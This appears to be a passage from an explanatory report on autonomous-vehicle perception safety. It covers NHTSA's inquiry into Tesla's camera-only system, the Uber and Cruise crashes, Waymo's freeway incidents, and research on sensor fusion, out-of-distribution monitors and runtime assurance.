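The phantom braking and the visibility crashes could both result from the same setting, but nobody has published the numbers that would show whether they do. NHTSA asked for those numbers: how often each version of the monitor was right and wrong, the threshold it used, and when Tesla adjusted it.

The NHTSA request that drew the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA called it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asked for the tests, reports and emails behind it. The document's content is not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not establish that Tesla thought it was a mistake to drop radar.

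Other requests are more likely to produce useful evidence. NHTSA asks for the distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long after an obstruction first appears the system detects it, issues an alert and disengages. NHTSA quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they match what the system can do.

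NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for answers on the radar document, the false-positive tuning, the crash details and five other subjects. Answers about the alert's colour and the detection distances were still due on 12 August. Tesla's replies do not appear to be public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published on 20 October, describes the investigation as continuing, and NHTSA has not announced a recall.

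The last safeguard in this design is an attentive driver, and NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla helps drivers stay attentive. Topka (2025), the head of the agency's defects office, wrote to the company objecting to a feature that encouraged drivers to use FSD when they appeared drowsy, because they might then be unable to supervise it.

### The argument for cameras alone

Musk first argued for dropping radar in a 2021 post, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*. He wrote that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more data per second than radar or lidar, so radar had to add enough useful signal to justify the trouble of integrating it. He later said that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.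 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said at a 2021 conference that a camera-only system trained on more than 1.5 petabytes of video now significantly outperformed the old combination of cameras and radar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

Car radars of that period could hardly measure height, so a bridge over the road could look like a stopped vehicle in the lane. Software that ignored such echoes to avoid braking for bridges would also ignore some stopped vehicles.

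Musk put the argument more sharply in 2025, asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (quoted in Teslarati). He believes this "sensor contention" increases risk. According to Krivonosov (2026), Tesla's software chief, Ashok Elluswamy, holds that cameras already supply enough information and that the hard part is understanding it. Cost matters as well. On a Tesla earnings call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk estimated that a Tesla costs about a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis. Cheap sensors also mean more cars on the road collecting training data.

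Musk is right that two sensors can disagree without showing which is wrong, as the 737 MAX's two vanes could. But the disagreement is also a warning, and a car can respond by slowing down. Without radar, no other sensor can provide that warning when glare blinds a camera. Musk also said such disagreements were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism replied that Waymo had been testing there since 2024, and Waymo has since carried passengers on freeways without a driver.

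Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar and that he overruled them.

### The argument for several kinds of sensor

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued in a talk that "weak sensing" makes safety level off too early for a car with no driver, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He said each tenfold cut in errors takes about ten times the effort, so a method that improves fastest at the start may stall before it is good enough. He accepts that people drive with eyes alone and that cameras are enough for a driver-assistance product.

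Dolgov's examples involve sensors that work on different physical principles. In a Phoenix dust storm, a camera was almost blind while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio waves, so darkness and low sun hardly affect them. Radar also works through fog and measures speed directly. When a branch stuck to a Waymo car where the wipers could not remove it, the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. This is fail-operational behaviour, which a car with only cameras can manage only if the remaining cameras cover the blocked view.

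When sensors disagree, Waymo's software combines their data instead of choosing one sensor to trust. A separate network processes each type of data, and the software merges the results before identifying what is there. This partly answers Musk's objection about conflicting sensors, but it leaves the weighting to a learned system, which can favor the wrong sensor without anyone noticing.

Camera systems also have to infer distance, which lidar measures. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes 3D vision systems, told IEEE Spectrum that software estimating distance from visual cues can mistake a child at 25 metres for an adult at 50. Using several types of sensor doesn't rule out simultaneous errors, because heavy rain, for example, degrades both lidar and cameras. Data are therefore needed to show how much safety the combination adds. Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher at ETH Zurich,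 overstated the case when he said in the same article that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

### Data that would settle the dispute

A fair test would keep the car, the roads and the software's general design the same and change only the sensors. Tesla may have records that come close to this. Its 2021–2022 Model S cars drove first with radar and then without it, so the records before and after the switch cover the same cars and many of the same drivers. But the software changed at the same time, so either change could explain a difference between the two periods.

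A cleaner method would be to train one system on camera data and another on camera and radar data, using recorded drives through fog, dust and low sun. Engineers could then compare how far away each detects a stopped car, how often each misses one, and how often each brakes unnecessarily. If the combined system detected cars from farther away but braked unnecessarily much more often, that would support Musk's point about contention. If it detected them from farther away with the same rate of false braking, only his argument about cost would remain. NHTSA's requests cover much of this information, including any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change.

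Company-wide crash rates cannot show whether Waymo's or Tesla's sensors are safer, because the two companies' cars drive on different roads and a Tesla owner usually sits ready to correct the system. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president who favours lidar and radar, acknowledged the lack of comparable measures in an interview for *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025).

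### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian who kept changing category

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The crash happened even though the car, a modified Volvo, had working cameras, radar and lidar and an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, which investigates some road crashes as well as aviation accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted the sensor data about her.

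| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
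| 1.2 | Bicycle | Entering the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than 100 metres away, but the software had trouble predicting her path. It predicted where an object would go from its past positions, and it discarded those positions each time it changed the object's classification. A person crossing at a steady walk therefore repeatedly looked like a new object that had not yet moved. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

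A second rule then removed the last chance to brake hard. Uber's engineers had been getting too many false alarms, so they made the system wait one second before responding to a sudden hazard, while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Airbus had put a 1.2-second hold into the A330's software for a similar reason. After Uber's one-second wait, the software braked fully only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the wait, it would have slowed to about 17 miles an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

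The car had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's simulations of its own product, but they suggest that a simple, separate braking system could have compensated when a complex one failed.

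The operator was looking at a phone for much of the drive, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its lack of effective checks on operators' attention. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. After the crash, the company removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed. Both changes altered how the software handled ambiguous input, and neither required a new sensor.

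### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

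The engineering firm Exponent, working with lawyers Cruise had hired to investigate, found that the car moved a second time because its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was designed to stay where it was after a serious frontal collision but to leave the traffic lane after a minor side impact, which is normally safer. A camera on the car's side still had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track her after the impact.

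Pulling over was a fail-safe response, and it would have suited the collision that the software mistakenly detected. A car, unlike a reactor, has no fixed safe state. The right response depends on what has just happened, so an error in perception can make a safety response dangerous. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them still after more kinds of collision. It estimated that without the change a similar crash could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That range is too wide to be of much use, except to show that ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault.

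The case is also a reason for caution about company accounts, because Cruise's first reports to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo has had the best published safety record of any driverless service, but in 2026 its cars repeatedly misjudged freeway construction sites. On 11 November California barred them from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had moved to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*,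 November 2026). Its city service continued, at more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

Patrol cars are easy for cameras, lidar and radar to detect. The system probably had trouble recognising that the patrol cars together meant the road was closed, which is closer to Elluswamy's account of the problem than to Dolgov's. Better sensing would not have helped a car that had detected the objects but misunderstood the scene. However, the Tesla crashes under investigation involve objects that the system failed to detect or lost track of, so this case does not show that cameras are enough.

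### What company crash rates can show

Fortune also reported Waymo's latest comparison, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. In an earlier release covering 220 million miles, they had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Electrek. The second figure counts only the more serious crashes, so it is based on few events. If human drivers would have had about 45 such crashes over that distance, a 94 per cent reduction leaves three. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80 to 99 per cent, which would be a large improvement at either end.

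This is stronger evidence than most company statistics because no driver corrects the car, so the record reflects the system's own driving. Waymo also posts its crash data for others to check, and US rules require it to report crashes to NHTSA. The human benchmark is weaker because it has to allow for minor crashes that drivers never report and for differences in roads and times of day. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

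Tesla's figures need more careful reading. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, at least seven times the roughly 699,000 for the average US driver. Teslas driven by hand with emergency braking and similar features active go about 2.1 million miles between such crashes, so the FSD figure is 2.4 to 2.7 times theirs. Even this comparison measures a person and FSD together against a person driving without it, and drivers may choose FSD for easier stretches and take over when the weather turns.

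An average over all conditions can also hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose 2 per cent of FSD miles are in glare, fog or dust, and the crash rate there is ten times the rate elsewhere. The overall crash rate would be only 18 per cent higher than if the cars handled poor visibility as well as clear air, and a 2.5-fold advantage over manual driving would shrink only to about 2.1-fold. Tesla's published averages are therefore compatible with a serious fault in how FSD detects poor visibility.

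Tesla has released one figure for bad weather. *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (ecomento, 2026) reports that the company ran more than 230,000 scenario tests with a 98 per cent success rate, which stayed above 98 per cent in rain and fog. A 2 per cent failure rate would mean about 4,600 failed tests. Whether that is reassuring depends on how thick the fog was and what Tesla counted as a failure.

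Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven only 380,000 miles by the summer of 2026. By Tesla's own figure, the average US driver would be expected to have about 0.5 major collisions over that distance, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety. Crash rates also omit the incidents on California freeways in which cars drove into a closed work zone and hit nobody. Regulators learned of that danger from the incidents, and Waymo's crash comparison would have been the same without them.

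## Laboratory tests: whether learned systems detect their own bad inputs

NHTSA asked Tesla how often its software detects blinded cameras, but the answers are not public. Researchers can measure this in openly available systems by deliberately damaging the sensor data. They know what was in the scene, and they apply the same damage to every system. However, nearly all of these tests replay recorded drives, so missing a car doesn't change what happens next.

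### Confident answers from bad data

A network that classifies images computes a score for each of its categories. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the scores for "pedestrian", "sign" and "shadow" are 4, 1 and 0, the network's confidence in "pedestrian" is 94 per cent. The softmax uses only the differences between the scores, so the much lower scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94 per cent. Training usually includes no category for "this image is unreadable", so the network assigns even an unreadable image to one of the other categories.

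Object detectors can also miss things in the scene. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, points out that a missed object may leave nothing in the output to score. Its method therefore monitors the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. Earlier research found the early layers of lidar detectors most useful for this, because they keep finer spatial detail.

Corrupted data can also pass the checks that catch a dead sensor. In *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026), the camera and lidar both stay connected, synchronised and calibrated while their data get worse, and the software processes the data as usual. Simulated snow cut one detector's score for finding cars from 85.9 to 34.6 out of 100. The detector averaged 73.7 over 20 kinds of corruption, so its average doesn't show how poorly it did in snow.

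Thai and colleagues trained small add-on modules to correct the sensor data before the detector combines it. The modules raised the score in snow to 54.7 and the average to 77.0, with no loss on clean data. But the modules do not report whether a sensor is healthy, so they would not signal a car to slow down in snow, where the detector still misses many vehicles.

### Why fused systems lean on one sensor

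Fusion means combining data from several sensors. In a learned system, training determines how much the network uses each sensor by adjusting the network to reduce its errors. Lidar measures distance directly, so once the network has learned to use it, few errors remain for the camera to correct. The network may therefore never learn to locate objects from images alone, and this weakness does not show while the lidar works.

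In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), Essl, Moscati and colleagues measured this by removing one type of sensor at a time. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there.

| Detector | Cameras and lidar | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, a widely used design | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
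| UniBEV, a design meant to tolerate a missing sensor | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| BEVFusion, modified and retrained with sensors missing | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing. The camera images held plenty of information, since a detector designed for cameras alone scores 0.55 on the same dataset. Training with sensors missing recovered some of the lost performance, but much less for the cameras than for the lidar.

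A system's layout can create the same dependence. *CrossRay3D* (2025) describes a detector that still scores 0.706 without any cameras. It explains that an older detector, TransFusion, fails without lidar because its two-stage design uses lidar to select which parts of the images to examine.

Systems that combine cameras with radar can depend mainly on the camera. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), corrupting the radar hardly affected object detection because the output came mostly from the camera data. This suggests that the radar would also add little if glare blinded the camera. Adding a radar does not by itself give a car the protection that Tesla's critics want from it.

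One remedy is to add a training penalty that discourages the network from drifting towards one dominant sensor, as *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) does. Another is to estimate how far to trust each sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues mapped camera and lidar reliability in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), and engineers can inspect the map before a car goes on the road. Using the map raised the scores of four fusion detectors by up to 1.3 points out of 100. The map depends on distance, direction and the density of laser points, so a dirty camera lens does not change it. *RAF* (2026) comes closer to a live check because it marks the parts of each camera image that weather has spoiled, but it does not yet judge lidar or radar.

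### Damaging the data

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors under 16 kinds of corruption, each at three severities. On average the detectors kept between 55 and 67 per cent of their scores on clean data. The detector with the best score on clean data was not the most robust.

Removing camera views had a fairly small effect on the detectors' scores, even when five of the six were gone. Given BEVFusion's results, this may only be because the detectors relied on lidar. Thinning the lidar data did much more harm, and thinning it and removing camera views together was among the most damaging tests. Fog had little effect until visibility dropped from 150 metres to 50, when the scores fell sharply. A system could therefore pass a test in moderate fog and still fail in thick fog.

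Essl and colleagues report that the detector BEVFusion scored 0.703 on clean data. They used a broader score that also counts errors in an object's position, size and speed.

| Corruption | Mild | Severe | Share of clean score kept when severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar with fewer beams | 0.634 | 0.305 | 43% |
| Fog | 0.648 | 0.345 | 49% |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 0.584 | 0.424 | 60% |
| Sensors out of step in time | 0.628 | 0.468 | 66% |
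| Motion blur | 0.669 | 0.499 | 71% |

With its cameras switched off, the same detector scored 0.536, better than it did with both sensors running but badly misaligned. Part of the gap may come from the way the test shifts the laser points, since that would hurt a lidar-only detector too. Still, the result is some evidence for Musk's view that a second sensor can make things worse. Training with missing sensors did little to solve this problem. The retrained version kept 77 per cent of its clean score on average, compared with 75 per cent for the original. Its software stops combining the sensors only when one is absent, so it keeps combining them when one is misaligned.

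Fusion clearly helps on clean data, and the benefit depends on how often the sensors fail on the same objects. Cao and colleagues ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent of them and the lidar detector 39.8 per cent. If the misses had been independent, about 21 per cent of the objects would have been missed by both detectors, but the actual figure was 31 per cent. Part of the difference arises because both detectors do worse at long range, but joint misses were more common than independence predicts in every distance band, including within 10 metres. The separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested also tended to fail on the same cases.

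Combining sensors can also reduce missed detections but increase false ones, as a one-of-two voting rule does. In the real traffic tests of *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), the camera alone missed 3.65 per cent of objects in a controlled setting and 6.2 per cent at an urban intersection in rain. The combined system missed about 0.3 per cent, but about 4.3 per cent of its detections were false.

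### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another defence is a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Many monitors score each input for familiarity, and the designer chooses a threshold. The usual test sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) calls this share the "false positive rate", because a "positive" result means the monitor judged the input familiar. For safety purposes, it is the rate at which the monitor misses unfamiliar inputs when it raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones.

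The results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18 per cent of images that were very different from the training categories, and 61 per cent of images that were closer to them. On an older test set, the best detector listed in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also missed 18 per cent, but on that paper's new, harder set the best detector missed about 65 per cent. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested one vision model on one set of unfamiliar images and found miss rates from 1.6 to 98.7 per cent, depending on which images counted as familiar.

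Damage to the images also impairs the monitors. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), six standard methods missed between 77 and 85 per cent of unfamiliar images on average when the corruption was most severe. The method that uses only the network's own confidence did worst, missing 85 per cent. One that also considers how high the scores are overall, and so can tell 4, 1 and 0 from −6, −9 and −10, missed 80 per cent. In bad weather, a car might fail to recognise objects and also fail to detect the problem.

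A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also far too high for driving, because a monitor checking ten camera images a second would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. A practical monitor has to take time to collect evidence over many images. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a monitor that adds up small signs of trouble and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. On average, it needed 8.2 time steps to detect a change when the designers knew its form in advance, and 12.4 when they did not. If each step took a tenth of a second, a car at 110 kilometres an hour would travel about 38 metres in 12.4 steps.

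Some systems can abstain, or decline to answer, when an input looks doubtful. Suppose one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the monitor that flags unfamiliar images misses 65 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 images, the system would abstain on 35 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, and would answer the other 65 unfamiliar ones as usual. Abstaining suits a system that sorts medical scans for a doctor, who can review the scans it declines to sort. A moving car must act on every image, so abstaining helps only if the car has a safe alternative.

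### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance supplies that alternative. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify, as long as a simpler one can take over in time. It works like this:

1. The complex controller, often a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle and checks the result against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to other cars.
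3. If the prediction stays within the limits, the vehicle carries out the command.
4. If not, a switching rule hands control to the simple controller, which might only brake and stay in the lane.
5. Control returns to the complex controller once the vehicle is safely inside the limits again.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. A car travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stopped truck needs 75 metres to stop if it takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap falls below 75 metres.

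The monitor can fail if it uses the same sensors as the controller. If the measured distance is 40 metres too long, the monitor switches when the truck is actually 35 metres away, and the car hits it at 20 metres per second. If the shared sensor misses the truck entirely, the monitor never switches. A larger safety margin helps only if the designer knows how large the sensor error can be. Giving the monitor its own sensor is more dependable. The factory braking system that Uber switched off in its test car had its own sensor.

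Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors in a driving simulator. They put faults into the car's high-level commands rather than its sensors, for example telling it to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. The car could obey these commands without hitting anything. Monitors that checked only for driving dangers, such as a collision ahead, sometimes intervened but detected none of the faulty commands. Each method was tested in 108 simulated drives.

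| Method | Faulty commands detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Monitor that checks the current state of the mission | 41% | 44% |
| Monitor that predicts the rest of the mission | 59% | 73% |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often intervened too late to save them. The best monitor still failed in about a quarter of the drives. The experiment gave every monitor correct information about the car and the road, so it did not test how any of them would perform with a bad sensor.

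Much of the wider research similarly assumes that a fault is known or that software can reliably infer it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues of how automated vehicles prepare for faults and surprises, found that planners mostly handle internal faults, such as a broken sensor, reactively, meaning that the vehicle changes its behaviour once something has identified the fault. In the accidents at Amsterdam and on the 737 MAX, identifying the fault was the hard part.

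The alternative is to plan for several possibilities at once and keep a safe response open for each. Zheng and colleagues find this approach mostly in planning for other road users. For example, a driver near a crossing hidden by a parked van slows down in case someone steps out. The same reasoning could apply to doubtful sensors. If the car in the earlier example can confirm only 50 metres of clear road in fog, it can stop within that distance at 20 metres per second or less, so it can slow to that speed without working out which sensor is wrong.

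Few tests cover the whole chain, from a corrupted sensor through the monitor to the fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system for automated vehicles with two monitors, one that compares different perception models and one that flags scenes unlike the training data. Both worked in early trials, but the trials tested them separately and gave no error rates. Nobody had yet tested the automatic switch to the fallback.

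### What simulated faults leave out

Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 routines for damaging camera, lidar and radar data. They acknowledge that the routines imitate the symptoms of a failing sensor without reproducing its physics, and that nobody has matched the severity levels to measurements of damaged hardware. The software applies at most one fault to each image or scan, although a few of the faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens with condensation.

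The larger gap is between recorded data and actual driving. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco applied 72 artificial corruptions to recordings, then tested those that ran fast enough on a Volkswagen driving at 20 kilometres an hour on a public street in Germany. One of the two systems tested used a neural network to steer from camera images, and the other used lidar to detect obstacles and plan a path around them.

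The recordings were a poor guide to failures on the road. For the camera system, the correlation between steering error in the recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. None of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was only 0.40. One kind of noise left 97 per cent of its detections intact, yet the drive ended in a collision at every severity. A different corruption removed about a quarter of the detections, and the car completed the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly vanish and reappear in the lidar data. They suspect that these gaps, which an average over a recording hides, disrupted the path planner.

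Realistic simulation can also be too slow to use in a moving car. Some lidar snow models took up to about 36 seconds to process one scan, but the car needed one every fifth of a second, so the road tests used cruder versions.

Artificial faults were more useful for training than for prediction. The team retrained the camera network on artificially corrupted images, then tested both versions in real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The original network completed one of 12 drives and the retrained one completed all 12. Both had learned to drive on the street where the tests took place. Twelve successes in 12 drives are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

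### Aircraft and reactors

US Air Force F-16s have used a form of runtime assurance since 2014, an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the margin runs out, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It needs a correct position, so it shares the weakness that false GPS positions exposed in airliners' terrain warnings. Learned software has also flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board as the fallback. Researchers are also studying monitors for camera-based landing, in work such as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026).

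In nuclear power, learned models have mostly been used to check sensors. In the 1990s, Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed a method that learns from records of normal operation how a plant's readings move together. It then estimates each reading from all the others, and a growing gap between the estimate and the actual reading suggests that the sensor is drifting. A bad sensor also distorts the estimates for working sensors, which can make it hard to tell which one has failed. A plant condition missing from the records can also look like a sensor fault.

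In 2000 the NRC accepted the principle of using such monitoring to calibrate instruments less often. Technicians would still calibrate at least one instrument in each matching group by hand at every refuelling, because instruments that drift together would agree with each other.

In both industries, the binding requirements are mainly general. An airliner's designers must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one, and that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. In US nuclear plants, safety systems must keep working after any single failure, and only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls.

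In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks designers to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The agency proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes software that stops learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning. Also in 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators issued joint principles on limiting the consequences if an AI component fails.

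A monitor that misses a fifth of unfamiliar images in its best tests falls far short of a standard of one failure in a billion hours. A designer who wants to use a learned component in a critical role therefore has to show that other equipment will catch its errors, and under the single-failure rule, that equipment cannot depend on the same sensor.
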